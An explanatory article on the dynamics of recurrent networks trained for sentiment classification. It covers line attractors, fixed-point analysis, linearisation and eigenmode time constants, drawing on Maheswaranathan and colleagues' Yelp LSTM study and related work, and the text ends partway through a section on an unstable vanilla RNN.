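# Line and simplex attractors in recurrent networks trained for sentiment and document classification

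## Recurrent networks, fixed points and line attractors

A recurrent neural network is a program that processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each element to the next. Engineers have used such networks for speech recognition, machine translation and text classification, though the leading language models now use other architectures, chiefly the transformer. Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs match the examples, but it doesn't show how the network computes those outputs, so trained networks had a reputation as black boxes. From 2019 on, researchers at Google, Stanford and the University of Washington analyzed text-classifying networks using dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics concerned with how a state changes over time under a fixed rule. They found that the hidden state works as a running total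 of the evidence in the text. In a network that sorts reviews into positive and negative, the total is a position along a line. In networks with more classes, it is a position in a plane, a triangle, a tetrahedron or a square.

Document classification assigns one or more labels to a text. *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) covers three kinds of label: unordered topics such as sports and politics, ranked grades such as one to five stars, and emotion tags, several of which can apply to the same text. The simplest form of sentiment classification has two labels, positive and negative.

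The usual baseline for such tasks is the bag-of-words model. It assigns one learned weight to each word in the vocabulary, adds up the weights of the words in the text, and compares the total with a threshold. If "delicious" has weight +2, "slow" has weight −1 and all other words have weight 0, then "delicious food, slow service" scores +1 and counts as positive. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues note in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) that such simple models do well at sentiment classification but miss obvious relations between words, especially negation. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words, so they receive the same score.

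The same model can also run word by word, starting from zero, adding each word's weight as it comes, and checking the total when the text ends. Integration here means adding up evidence in this way and keeping a running total. A recurrent network could do exactly this with a single number, but it could also do much more, since it has hundreds of numbers and a nonlinear rule for updating them. Only examining a trained network can show how far it departs from plain addition.

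### The recurrent update and its gates

A table of learned vectors, the embedding, first turns each word into a list of numbers x. In the networks that Aitken and colleagues trained on natural texts, the vocabulary has 32,768 entries and each embedding has 128 numbers. The network then applies one and the same function F at every step:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state before word t and hₜ the hidden state after it. When the last word, number T, has gone through, a linear layer converts the final hidden state into one score per class:

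y = W h_T + b

Each row of W is the readout vector for one class. The score of a class is the dot product of its readout vector with the final state h_T, plus a constant, so the score depends only on how far h_T lies along that vector. Any component of h_T perpendicular to all the readout vectors does not affect the answer.

The studies of text classification repeatedly use four choices of F. The oldest, the vanilla RNN, multiplies the previous state and the current word by weight matrices, adds a constant vector, and passes each number through a squashing function such as tanh. It recomputes every unit's value at every word, so it can hold a value steady only if the weights make the update return that same value.

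Gates make it easier to hold on to old values. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced the update gate RNN, or UGRNN, as a minimal design of this type. It computes the vanilla update as a mere candidate, c, and adds a single gate, g:

cₜ = tanh(W_ch hₜ₋₁ + W_cx xₜ + b_c)

gₜ = σ(W_gh hₜ₋₁ + W_gx xₜ + b_g)

hₜ = gₜ · hₜ₋₁ + (1 − gₜ) · cₜ

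The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the dot in the last line denotes unit-by-unit multiplication. A unit keeps its old value when g is 1, takes the candidate value when g is 0, and takes a weighted average of the two when g is in between. Since g depends on both the state and the word, the same unit can keep its value at one word and change it at the next. Collins and colleagues also included a tunable constant in the gate, following the common practice of giving LSTMs and GRUs a large starting bias to make training easier.

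*Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) introduced the gated recurrent unit, or GRU. The GRU has the same update gate and adds a reset gate, which scales the previous state before it enters the candidate. When the reset gate is near 0, the candidate depends only on the current word, and the unit can drop what it held. Each unit has its own pair of gates, so different units can work on different time scales.

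Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published the long short-term memory network (LSTM) in 1997. It keeps two vectors, a memory cell and an output. A forget gate sets how much of the cell is kept at each word, an input gate sets how much new content is added, and an output gate sets how much of the cell appears in the output vector. For analysis, the LSTM's hidden state consists of both vectors, so the LSTMs of Aitken and colleagues have a state of 512 numbers, while their GRUs and UGRNNs have 256.

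It is unclear how much these differences matter. Cho and colleagues reported that a tanh unit without gates gave no meaningful result in their translation work. Collins and colleagues later tuned each architecture with hundreds to thousands of training runs per task, and concluded that the advantage of gated networks is almost entirely that they are easier to train. With enough tuning, all the architectures could store about five bits of information about the task per parameter, with the vanilla RNN storing slightly more than the others, and about one real number from the input history per hidden unit. By that measure, a network with 256 units can store about 256 numbers, while a classifier that adds up valence, the positive or negative weight of words, needs to store only one.

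### Finding the fixed points

A plot of all 256 or 512 units over the course of a review is a tangle of rising and falling curves that is hard to interpret. An alternative is to treat the hidden state as a whole and find the states that change little or not at all when the input is zero. A state h⋆ is a fixed point if F(h⋆, 0) = h⋆, and an approximate fixed point, or slow point, if F(h⋆, 0) ≈ h⋆. To carry a total across a stretch of uninformative words, the network has to represent totals with fixed or slow points.

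Zero input can stand in for text because it is close to the average word embedding, though not to that of any particular word. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the average embedding over all words was within 0.008 of the zero vector. They repeated the linear analysis described below around that average and got the same results.

The search for such points is an optimisation problem. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, a paper that appeared in the journal *Neural Computation* in 2013, proposed to measure the speed of the state and to look for places where it is small or zero. For a network that moves in discrete steps, the quantity is

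q(h) = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

with N the number of units. The weights stay frozen. The computer starts from some hidden state and changes the state itself, step by step, in whatever direction lowers q, until q reaches zero, falls below a chosen threshold, or stops falling.

Each run finds one point, and q can have many minima, so the search needs many starting states. Sussillo and Barak chose starting states from the paths the network follows while doing its task. Maheswaranathan and colleagues sampled from the states their networks visited, and Aitken and colleagues did the same but added a little random noise to cover nearby states as well. Starting from these states keeps the search in the region that matters for the task, but it also means that the method does not give a complete list of a network's fixed points.

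An alternative is to run the network on zero input until it settles, but this finds only stable fixed points, to which nearby states return. Minimising q also finds saddles, which are fixed points that attract from most directions and repel along a few. It finds slow points too, where the state slows down without stopping, and Sussillo and Barak argue that these deserve the same attention. Few realistic tasks need infinite memory, so training may need to produce only slow points. With noise, a very slow point and a true fixed point can also be impossible to tell apart.

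Maheswaranathan and colleagues accepted a point when q fell below 10⁻⁸, and saw similar results with other thresholds. At that value, a typical unit changes by about 0.0001 per word. Even if it drifted in one direction at a constant rate, it would move less than 0.02 over a 175-word review, which is small for a unit whose value can range from −1 to 1.

The search finds points in a space of several hundred dimensions, and principal components analysis can help show how they are arranged. It finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. If two or three of these directions account for nearly all the variance, plotting the points along them shows their arrangement with little distortion.

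### Linearisation, modes and time constants

A fixed point shows where the state can rest. What happens to a state near it, and what a word does to that state, follows from a linear approximation. Write the hidden state as the fixed point plus a small displacement, h = h⋆ + Δh, and expand F to first order around h⋆ and zero input:

hₜ ≈ F(h⋆, 0) + J_rec Δhₜ₋₁ + J_inp xₜ

J_rec, the recurrent Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of the next hidden state with respect to the current one. J_inp, the input Jacobian, holds the derivatives with respect to the input word. Because F(h⋆, 0) is approximately h⋆, subtracting h⋆ from both sides leaves

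Δhₜ ≈ J_rec Δhₜ₋₁ + J_inp xₜ

Because this system is linear, the effects of separate words add. A word x that comes k steps before the end of the text first displaces the state by J_inp x. Each later step multiplies that displacement by J_rec, so the word contributes (J_rec)^k J_inp x to the final state.

Repeated multiplication by a matrix becomes easy to follow in terms of its eigenvectors. A right eigenvector r of J_rec is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, by a factor λ, the eigenvalue: J_rec r = λr. Every right eigenvector has a matching left eigenvector ℓ, and the two sets fit together so that ℓ · r is 1 for a matching pair and 0 for any other. Each pair with its eigenvalue makes up one mode. With the modes numbered by a, the contribution of the word is

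Σₐ λₐᵏ (ℓₐ · J_inp x) rₐ

In the formula, the input Jacobian converts a word into an immediate change in the state. The overlap of that change with the left eigenvector ℓₐ determines how much of it enters mode a. The factor λₐᵏ gives the fraction that remains after k further words, and the right eigenvector rₐ gives the direction in state space along which it lies. The left and right eigenvectors would coincide if J_rec were symmetric, but in trained networks it is not, so the direction that determines a mode's input can differ from the direction in which the result is stored.

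The eigenvalue also translates into a length of text. A displacement along a mode shrinks as λᵗ, and an exponential decay with time constant τ shrinks as e^(−t/τ). Setting the two equal gives λ = e^(−1/τ), and hence

τ = 1 / |ln|λ||

After τ words, about 37% of the displacement remains. The inner absolute value handles complex eigenvalues, for which the displacement oscillates as it decays. The outer absolute value keeps τ positive. If an eigenvalue's magnitude is above 1, the displacement grows instead, and the network would amplify the effect of early words.

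Memory over long texts therefore requires at least one eigenvalue very close to 1. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) attributes gated units' ability to learn long dependencies to computation paths along which the product of derivatives stays close to 1. When a UGRNN unit's gate is near 1, the unit copies its old value almost unchanged, so the derivative of the new value with respect to the old one is close to 1. A vanilla RNN has no gate, so its weights alone must produce a derivative close to 1.

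Both Jacobians depend on the fixed point, so a network with a line of fixed points has a different linear system at each one. According to Sussillo and Barak, a linear model is useful near a point only if the linear term outweighs both the remaining motion at that point and the quadratic term that the expansion drops. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) fits nonlinear models on curved surfaces tangent to the eigenvector directions at a fixed point. The text-classification studies of 2019 and 2020 use the linear approximation.

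### A network with two units

A network small enough to compute by hand shows what the modes do. Let it have two units, u₁ and u₂, and let each word carry a valence v, positive, negative or zero. The update is

new u₁ = u₁ − 0.5 u₂ + 2v

new u₂ = 0.5 u₂ + v

When v = 0, the fixed points are the points on the u₁ axis, where u₂ = 0. The mode with λ = 1 has right eigenvector (1, 0), which points along that axis, and left eigenvector (1, −1). The mode with λ = 0.5 has right eigenvector (1, 1) and left eigenvector (0, 1). A word of valence +1 pushes the state by (2, 1). The dot product of this push with either left eigenvector is 1, so the word contributes equally to both modes.

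Five words of valence +1, 0, −1, +1 and +1, starting from the state (0, 0), give the following:

| Word | Valence | Amount in mode λ = 1 | Amount in mode λ = 0.5 | State (u₁, u₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | (2, 1) |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | −0.75 | (−0.75, −0.75) |
| 4 | +1 | 1 | 0.625 | (1.625, 0.625) |
| 5 | +1 | 2 | 1.3125 | (3.3125, 1.3125) |

The mode with λ = 1 ends at 2, the exact sum of the valences. The other mode, which decays quickly, ends at 1.3125, of which the last word contributes 1 and the first word only 0.0625. Moving the negative word to the end of the sequence leaves the sum at 2 but changes the fast mode from 1.3125 to −0.1875. The λ = 1 mode stores a total that does not depend on word order, while the fast mode mainly reflects the most recent words, with a time constant of about 1.4 words.

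Five neutral words at the end would bring the state to about (2.04, 0.04), nearly back on the line of fixed points, at the position that encodes the total. This is a line attractor, a line of fixed points to which nearby states return, so position along it can store a number.

To find what a network will retain of a word, one projects the word's push onto the left eigenvector of a slow mode. The size of the immediate reaction can mislead. For example, if some other input pushed the state by (1, 1), unit u₁ would immediately rise by 1, which would look like a change in the total. But the dot product of (1, 1) with the left eigenvector (1, −1) is zero, so the push adds nothing to the mode with λ = 1 and fades completely.

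Trained networks do not reach λ = 1 exactly, and small shortfalls add up over a long text. Maheswaranathan and colleagues report an average review length of about 175 words in their Yelp dataset, and Aitken and colleagues report 143 in theirs. With λ = 0.999, the time constant is about 1,000 words, and 0.999¹⁷⁵ ≈ 0.84, so about 84% of the first word's effect remains after 175 words. With λ = 0.99, the time constant is about 100 words and only 17% remains. A classifier whose slowest mode had λ = 0.99 would therefore weight the end of such a review nearly six times as heavily as the beginning. An eigenvalue of 1.01 would instead magnify the first word's effect almost sixfold. Whether a mode can integrate a whole document depends on its time constant relative to the document's length.

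### Where the method came from

The line attractor entered the study of neural networks through research on eye movements. When a person looks to one side and keeps looking there, a circuit in the brainstem and cerebellum has to send a steady signal to the eye muscles after the command to move has ended. *How the brain keeps the eyes still* (Seung, 1996) proposed that the circuit's persistent activity patterns form an attractive line of fixed points, with one point for each horizontal eye position. Positive feedback within the circuit offsets the natural decay of the activity, and learning has to tune this feedback precisely to hold λ, as used above, at 1.

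*Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator*, a later study of the same circuit, describes a model in which the return to the line has a preferred direction. Noise then makes the state drift systematically toward the central eye position, so one could describe the circuit as having a single fixed point instead of a line. Whether "line attractor" is the right name can depend on the amount of noise and the length of observation. The same is true of artificial networks with approximate fixed points.

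Whereas Seung had reinterpreted existing recordings in light of a hypothesis, Sussillo and Barak wanted a procedure for networks whose mechanism nobody knew in advance. One of their test cases was a network of 1,000 units trained to hold three bits, each of which an input pulse could set to +1 or −1. A search from 600 starting states found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits, and most of the others were saddles between them. When they increased the size of a pulse in small steps, the network's state passed closer and closer to a saddle until it crossed into the next memory. This is good evidence that the network used the saddle to switch.

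Another of Sussillo and Barak's networks, with 100 units, more closely resembles the text classifiers. It was trained to output the average of the last two input pulses, which requires a memory for two numbers. The search revealed an approximate plane attractor, a two-dimensional sheet of slow points with two slow modes at each point and fast decay in all other directions. Only two points in the sheet were true fixed points. To make the slow drift visible, Sussillo and Barak ran the network for 1,000 seconds from points on the sheet. A normal trial lasted about 30 seconds, so the sheet was effectively stationary within a trial. When they added random noise to the recurrent weights, the slow points became less slow, but the sheet stayed roughly in place and the mean squared error of the output remained below 0.01.

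These networks ran in continuous time, and Sussillo and Barak expected no difficulty in extending the method to networks that run in discrete steps. They deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether the technique would help with higher-dimensional ones. In 2018 Golub and Sussillo released FixedPointFinder, a toolbox that automates the search for fixed points in networks written in TensorFlow, a machine learning library. The documentation of canns, a current package, describes a tool of the same name that minimises the same quantity q, up to a constant factor. In 2019 Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied the search to networks trained on real reviews, where the input is a different word at every step and nobody had specified how many quantities the network should store.

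## An LSTM that classifies Yelp reviews as positive or negative

Maheswaranathan and colleagues' main example is an LSTM that classifies Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses as positive or negative. The dataset has 500,000 reviews. The LSTM labels 95.05% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 93.37% for a bag-of-words model.

Hardly any of the LSTM's hidden units have an obvious meaning when their activations are plotted over a review. Some units in recurrent networks do follow a recognisable feature of the text, but it was unclear how much these units matter.

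### The sentiment neuron

The best-known case of a recognisable unit comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte of text, roughly the next character, without using sentiment labels. After a month of training, they ran labelled reviews through the network and fitted a logistic regression, a classifier that thresholds a weighted sum, to the final state.

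One unit's weight stood out in this classifier. On IMDB, a dataset of movie reviews, a threshold on that unit alone gave 92.30% accuracy, while all 4,096 units together gave 92.88%. Radford and colleagues concluded that this single unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the network had kept. When they fixed the unit at +1 or −1 and had the network write reviews, the reviews were positive or negative, respectively. They suggested that the LSTM's gates might explain why sentiment was concentrated in one unit. Gates act on each unit separately, which may favour storing a quantity in one unit over spreading it across many.

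Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much the classifier depends on the sentiment neuron by deleting it and refitting the classifier to the remaining 4,095 units. Accuracy fell only from 92.28% to 91.77% on IMDB, and it rose slightly, from 91.76% to 91.87%, on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of single sentences from movie reviews. Most of 1,000 random sets of 100 units also did better on the Treebank than the sentiment neuron did alone. The other units therefore contained a good deal of information about sentiment.

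These findings are compatible if the network stores sentiment along a direction in state space. If a running total s lies along a vector m of length 1, unit i holds mᵢs plus any other signals it carries. A unit with a large entry mᵢ follows the total closely and looks like a sentiment neuron. A hundred units with small entries can jointly reveal the total, and deleting one of them leaves many other imperfect copies. This is a conjecture about Radford's network, since neither team looked for its fixed points. In later language models, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction captures most of the sentiment across a range of models, and that intervening along it affects the output.

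Donnelly and Roegiest also appended the word "Wonderful" to every test sentence of the Treebank. Accuracy dropped from 91.76% to 52.17%, about the level of guessing. On IMDB reviews, which are roughly ten times as long, one added word had little effect, but ten lowered accuracy to 50.30%. They took this as evidence that the final state depends too much on the latest input. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because a plain running total would also change sign if the added words had enough weight. Putting the same words at the beginning would have distinguished the two explanations, since a running total is the same wherever the words appear.

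### The states the network visits

Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed the whole hidden state at once. They ran 1,000 test reviews of about 175 words each through the LSTM and collected the state after every word, which gave about 175,000 states. They then applied principal components analysis and found that two or three components accounted for about 90% of the variance. The states of an untrained LSTM on the same reviews spread over many more dimensions, so training produced the low dimensionality.

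In the plane of the first two components, the network's state starts at the same central point for every review and moves in small steps. Words such as "amazing" and "great" move it toward the positive end, "bad" and "horrible" move it toward the negative end, and neutral words have little effect, so the paths of positive and negative reviews gradually separate.

This picture suggests a line attractor but doesn't prove one. A network with just two stable states, one for each verdict, could produce similar paths. Its state would leave the centre after a few informative words and then move toward the nearer stable state without any further evidence. But on a line attractor, the state should stay where the last informative word left it, because every point on the line is a fixed point. Principal components also measure only how much the states vary, so the remaining 10% of the variance could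 still affect the answer, for instance by changing how the network responds to the next word.

### Four predictions

Maheswaranathan and colleagues derived four predictions from the line attractor hypothesis:

1. The fixed points form an approximately one-dimensional curve that runs in the direction of the readout vector.
2. All the fixed points are attracting and marginally stable. Without input, the state moves quickly to the closest fixed point and then hardly changes.
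3. Near each fixed point, positive and negative words have effects on the state that a linear boundary can separate.
4. The recurrent dynamics add up these effects along the curve of fixed points.

"Marginally stable" means that one eigenvalue of the recurrent Jacobian is about 1 and the others are smaller in magnitude.

### The curve of fixed points

The search described in the previous section found about 500 approximate fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues projected them onto the principal components of the states that the network visits. The fixed points lay along a thin curve whose main direction, m, matched that of the readout vector. The components also captured a very high share of the variance among the fixed points, so the network's states seem to stay close to the curve while it processes a review.

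A projection can make a complicated shape look simple, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues also worked in the full state space. They used locally linear embedding, a method that describes each point by its position relative to its neighbours and then finds a small number of coordinates that preserve these relations. They used it to give each fixed point a single coordinate θ between −1 and 1. This coordinate agreed well with the point's position along the curve in the plot of principal components. The method does not guarantee this agreement, so it is better evidence of a simple shape than θ alone, which the method can produce for any set of points.

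The fixed points filled the whole range, whereas a network with two stable states would have had a fixed point at each end and perhaps a saddle between them.

### Settling and forgetting

To test whether the state comes to rest, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started the LSTM from randomly chosen states that had occurred in the test reviews and ran it with no input. They measured the distance moved per step relative to the size of the state:

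‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖ / ‖hₜ‖

This quantity approached zero within a few steps in all cases, and it was often small from the start. The test used the full nonlinear network, so the result does not depend on any approximation.

This test can't show that the resting places form a line, though. A displacement along a mode with a time constant of 100 words shrinks by about 1% per word, so the state would look nearly still while it slowly moved toward the line. A broad sheet of slow points could also pass the test. Telling a line from a sheet requires knowing how many slow modes there are.

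At nearly every fixed point, almost all modes of the recurrent Jacobian were stable, and only a few eigenvalues clustered around magnitude 1. The slowest mode had a time constant of roughly 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of roughly 100. All the others decayed faster. By the end of an average review, the slowest mode keeps most of the first word's contribution. The next two lose most of it but keep about 42% of the contribution of a word in the middle of the review.

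The network therefore has one mode that can add up sentiment across a whole review and two that keep a fading record of its later part. Maheswaranathan and colleagues analyzed only the slowest mode but noted that several modes probably contribute to the network's performance.

The time constants also vary along the curve, with that of the slowest mode ranging from hundreds to thousands of words. At a fixed point where it is 300 words, about 56% of a contribution would remain after 175 more words, compared with about 94% where it is 3,000. How long the network retains a piece of evidence therefore depends partly on how positive or negative it has judged the review to be so far. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper in December 2019, noted this variation and asked whether evidence accumulates faster where the state drifts more.

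Using a different method, Naiman and Azencot (2021), in *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, found more than one long-lived mode in a similar network, a GRU with 256 units trained on IMDB reviews. They fitted one matrix C to the recorded hidden states of 64 reviews instead of linearising the network at many fixed points. They chose C so that multiplying a state by it gave the best prediction of the next state. Four eigenvalues of C had a magnitude above 0.99. By the formula for τ, their time constants are roughly 10,000, 285 and, for a pair of complex eigenvalues, 172 words. Naiman and Azencot attributed the tracking of positive words to two of the four modes and that of negative words to the other two, and argued that the attracting surface has more than one dimension.

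However, their eigenvalues measure something different from those of the recurrent Jacobian. Naiman and Azencot discarded the input words, so C has to include the words' typical effect on the state. They also padded every review with zeros to a length of 1,000, though fewer than 2% of IMDB reviews reach even 800 words. A large share of the fitted steps was therefore padding, during which a network with slow points would hardly move, and such steps pull eigenvalues toward 1. The result is a reason to take the secondary slow modes seriously, but it doesn't refute the line attractor in the Yelp LSTM, which also has secondary slow modes.

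The fixed points in the Yelp LSTM are only approximate, which raises the question of whether the curve they form should be called an attractor. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) gives four conditions under which a small change to a network's dynamics would turn a slow surface into an exact continuous attractor. These are that (1) positions on the surface correspond smoothly and approximately one-to-one to the remembered values, (2) the memory's drift stays below some bound, (3) the memory withstands noise in the state, and (4) it withstands noise in the dynamics. In the Yelp LSTM, the coordinate θ bears on the first condition, the low speed at the fixed points on the second, and the decay of displacements away from the curve on the third. None of the four predictions concerns noise in the dynamics.

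### What one word contributes

The position of the LSTM's state along a line of fixed points could represent any number. To test whether it represents evidence about sentiment, Maheswaranathan and colleagues examined how positive, negative and neutral words change the state. They chose 100 words of each kind by the sign and size of their learned weights in a separate bag-of-words classifier, so that the choice did not depend on the LSTM.

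For each word vector x, they computed J_inp x, a linear estimate of the word's deflection (the immediate change it causes in the hidden state). Around each fixed point, positive words pushed the state in one direction and negative words pushed it in the opposite direction, while neutral words had much smaller effects. This confirmed the third prediction.

The lasting part of this change is its overlap with ℓ₁, the left eigenvector of the slowest mode:

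ℓ₁ᵀ J_inp x

Maheswaranathan and colleagues call this number the input projection. It was close to zero for neutral words. For positive and negative words, it was larger in magnitude and had opposite signs at all the fixed points along the curve. The direction that separates positive from negative words also lined up with ℓ₁, so the network retains the difference that matters for its task.

The mode stores this amount along its right eigenvector r₁. With an eigenvalue of about 1, the word's contribution to the final state is therefore approximately

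r₁ (ℓ₁ᵀ J_inp x)

wherever in the review the word stands. For the state to move from one resting place to the next, r₁ has to point along the curve of fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed the overlap r₁ᵀm at every fixed point and compared it with the overlap for random vectors of the same length. In a space of several hundred dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical overlap of a few hundredths. The measured overlaps were far higher.

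This alignment is less independent of the first prediction than it may seem. Suppose that the fixed points formed a perfectly smooth and exact curve h⋆(θ). Then F(h⋆(θ), 0) = h⋆(θ) would hold for every θ, and differentiating both sides with respect to θ would give

J_rec (dh⋆/dθ) = dh⋆/dθ

If the fixed points formed an exact continuous curve, the curve's direction at each point would be a right eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The trained network has 500 separate, approximate fixed points, so the measured alignment checks that they behave like parts of one continuous curve. The left eigenvector also favours words with strong valence, and the curve runs along the readout vector. Neither result follows from the existence of a continuous curve, and together they provide most of the evidence that the curve serves to classify reviews.

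Together the pieces give a formula for the network's answer. Let w be the readout vector. The score of a review is then approximately

score ≈ constant + Σₜ (w · r₁)(ℓ₁ᵀ J_inp xₜ)

The sum has one term for each word, and each term depends only on that word, so the formula is a bag-of-words model in which word x has weight (w · r₁)(ℓ₁ᵀ J_inp x). The formula treats the eigenvectors and the input Jacobian as constant, but in the network they vary somewhat between fixed points, so a word's weight can depend on the current total. Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that in nearly all cases the network's key activity is counting positive and negative words.

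The LSTM misclassifies 4.95% of the test reviews and the bag-of-words model 6.63%, so the LSTM makes about a quarter fewer errors. The formula can't naturally explain this advantage, because it adds up fixed word weights and ignores word order. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that an unknown mechanism handles phrases such as "not bad", and their reviewer complained that the paper mentions such pairs without analysing them. The evidence is also limited to clear cases, because the test words were selected by their bag-of-words weights. Agreement on these words does not establish that the LSTM gives the right weight to the thousands of words in between.

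### How good the linear approximation is

The eigenvectors and the input projection come from a linear approximation, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues checked it against the real network. At every word of a test review they took the true hidden state hₜ, found the nearest fixed point h⋆, and computed the next state in two ways, once with the full LSTM and once with the linear formula

h_lin = h⋆ + J_rec (hₜ − h⋆) + J_inp xₜ

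The difference between the two results was typically about 10% of the length of the true next state.

An error of 10% can be large compared with the change a single word makes, because the error is relative to the whole state and one word usually changes the state only a little. If the state had length 10 and a word moved it by 0.5, a 10% error would be twice as large as the movement. The direction of the error also matters, because an error in the fast modes vanishes within a few words, while one in the slowest mode remains.

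The check also restarts from the true state at every word, so no error carries over to the next. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues instead let the linear system run on its own output for many words, the errors accumulated and its path diverged from that of the LSTM. A short calculation shows why an integrator is especially prone to this. Suppose that the approximation makes the same error e in a mode at every step. After T steps the accumulated error is

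e (1 + λ + λ² + … + λᵀ⁻¹) = e (1 − λᵀ) / (1 − λ)

For a fast mode with λ = 0.5, this never exceeds 2e. A slow mode with λ = 0.999 preserves errors as well as it preserves evidence, so the total is about 161e after 175 words. If the errors have the same size but random signs, they partly cancel, but the typical total is still about 12e.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues reported, in their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers and again in the published paper, that the linearised network classifies much worse than the LSTM. They attributed this to small errors that build up over a document. A linear recurrent model trained directly on the reviews was only around 3% worse than the LSTM. Linear dynamics can therefore do most of the task, and the linearised network performs poorly because of errors in approximating this particular LSTM.

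A linear recurrent model can do well here because, with λ = 1, it can reproduce any bag-of-words model exactly. If "3%" means percentage points on Yelp, the directly trained model reached about 92%, slightly below the bag-of-words model's 93.37%, so the remaining gap need not come entirely from a lack of expressive power. The directly trained model's result shows that counting words is a good strategy for the task, but evidence that the LSTM uses this strategy has to come from the LSTM itself.

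Most of that evidence still holds even though the linearised network failed. The search for fixed points and the test of settling without input both used the full nonlinear update. The Jacobians are exact derivatives at the fixed points, so the time constants and eigenvectors correctly describe how small disturbances evolve there. Extending this description to real words is less secure, because a word vector may be large enough for the neglected nonlinear terms to matter, and the state may lie some way off the curve when the word arrives. The one-step error of 10% includes both effects. The failure does rule out the stronger claim that a single linear system could replace the LSTM. It also leaves the explanation without its most direct test, which is whether the simplified network classifies each review as the LSTM does.

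### A linear model trained alongside the network

Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, tried to fix two problems with the earlier procedure. The linearised system accumulates error, which limited the 2019 analysis to predicting one step ahead, and the method does not specify which fixed point to linearise around when the state lies between several.

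There is also a theoretical worry about linearising, which is usually justified by the Hartman–Grobman theorem. Under this theorem, a nonlinear system near a fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linearisation, provided that no eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1. An ideal line attractor violates this condition at every point. Smith and colleagues remark that fixed points of this kind have not seemed to cause major trouble in practice.

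Their solution trains a recurrent network F together with a second, linear system that has its own state a. At every step, an additional small network E looks at the previous linear state and proposes a point around which to linearise:

eₜ = E(aₜ₋₁)

aₜ = eₜ + J_rec(eₜ)(aₜ₋₁ − eₜ) + J_inp(eₜ) xₜ

Here x is the input minus the linearisation point, which is usually zero. The Jacobians come from F, so the two systems share their weights. Training optimises both systems for the task and adds two penalties. One grows when the proposed points eₜ are not fixed points of F, and the other grows when the linear state departs from the true hidden state. After training, the linear system can run for a whole trial using its own output.

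Smith and colleagues tried this on two artificial tasks and one set of brain recordings. In the first task, a GRU with 100 units had to remember three bits. In the second, a vanilla RNN with 128 units had to add up one of two streams of noisy numbers, with a signal indicating which one. On both tasks, the new linear system followed its network through entire trials with much less error than the older method, even though the older method again received the true state at every step. The recordings came from 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements over 2,296 trials. The linear system also stayed close to the network that generated this activity, and it used the same set of linear dynamics throughout.

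The adding task is the closest to sentiment classification. Smith and colleagues found a single mode with an eigenvalue of 1 for the relevant stream and fast decay in the other modes. An ordinary RNN, trained without the linear partner, reached basically the same solution. On the memory task, an ordinary GRU had stable fixed points for the eight memories with saddles between them, but the jointly trained GRU relied on eight marginally stable points instead. The method can therefore produce a network that is easy to linearise when ordinary training would not, and in that case we can infer little about the ordinary network from the method's accuracy.

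None of the three tests involved text. Trials in both artificial tasks lasted 25 steps, about a seventh of the length of an average Yelp review, and the inputs came from a few channels instead of a vocabulary of thousands of words. The monkey trials had 180 steps, about as many as an average review has words, but the network generated each trial from an inferred starting state and did not receive a new word at every step. Smith and colleagues showed that a network can be trained to avoid accumulated error, but they did not apply the method to the Yelp LSTM or any other sentiment classifier.

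## Four architectures and three review datasets

The Yelp LSTM is one of twelve networks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed in 2019. They trained four architectures (LSTM, GRU, UGRNN and vanilla RNN) on each of three datasets: the 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 strongly positive or negative movie reviews from IMDB, and the 11,855 sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For each combination, they picked the network that did best on a held-out validation set.

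They then repeated most of the Yelp LSTM analysis on each network. They compared the spread of the hidden states before and after training, located the approximate fixed points, and computed the time constant at each position along the curve. They also measured the deflections caused by positive, negative and neutral words, the input projections of 100 words of each kind, and the overlap r₁ᵀm between the slowest mode and the curve. For the Yelp LSTM alone, they also reported how well the linear approximation predicts the next state.

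They concluded that each network solves the task by approximately the same mechanism, whatever its architecture or dataset, and called this a "surprising near-universality". The exception is the vanilla RNN trained on Yelp. *Line Attractor Dynamics in Recurrent Networks for Sentiment Classification* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019), an earlier workshop paper, had made the same claim without the qualifier "near".

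### The vanilla RNN on Yelp

This network has an unstable oscillation, which is visible in the distribution of its hidden states. In a linear approximation, such an oscillation comes from a pair of complex eigenvalues of the recurrent Jacobian,

λ = ρ (cos φ ± i sin φ), with ρ > 1

After k words, a disturbance in the corresponding plane has rotated by kφ and grown by a factor of ρᵏ. Because tanh keeps every unit between −1 and 1, the growth must eventually stop, but the state may keep circling instead of settling.

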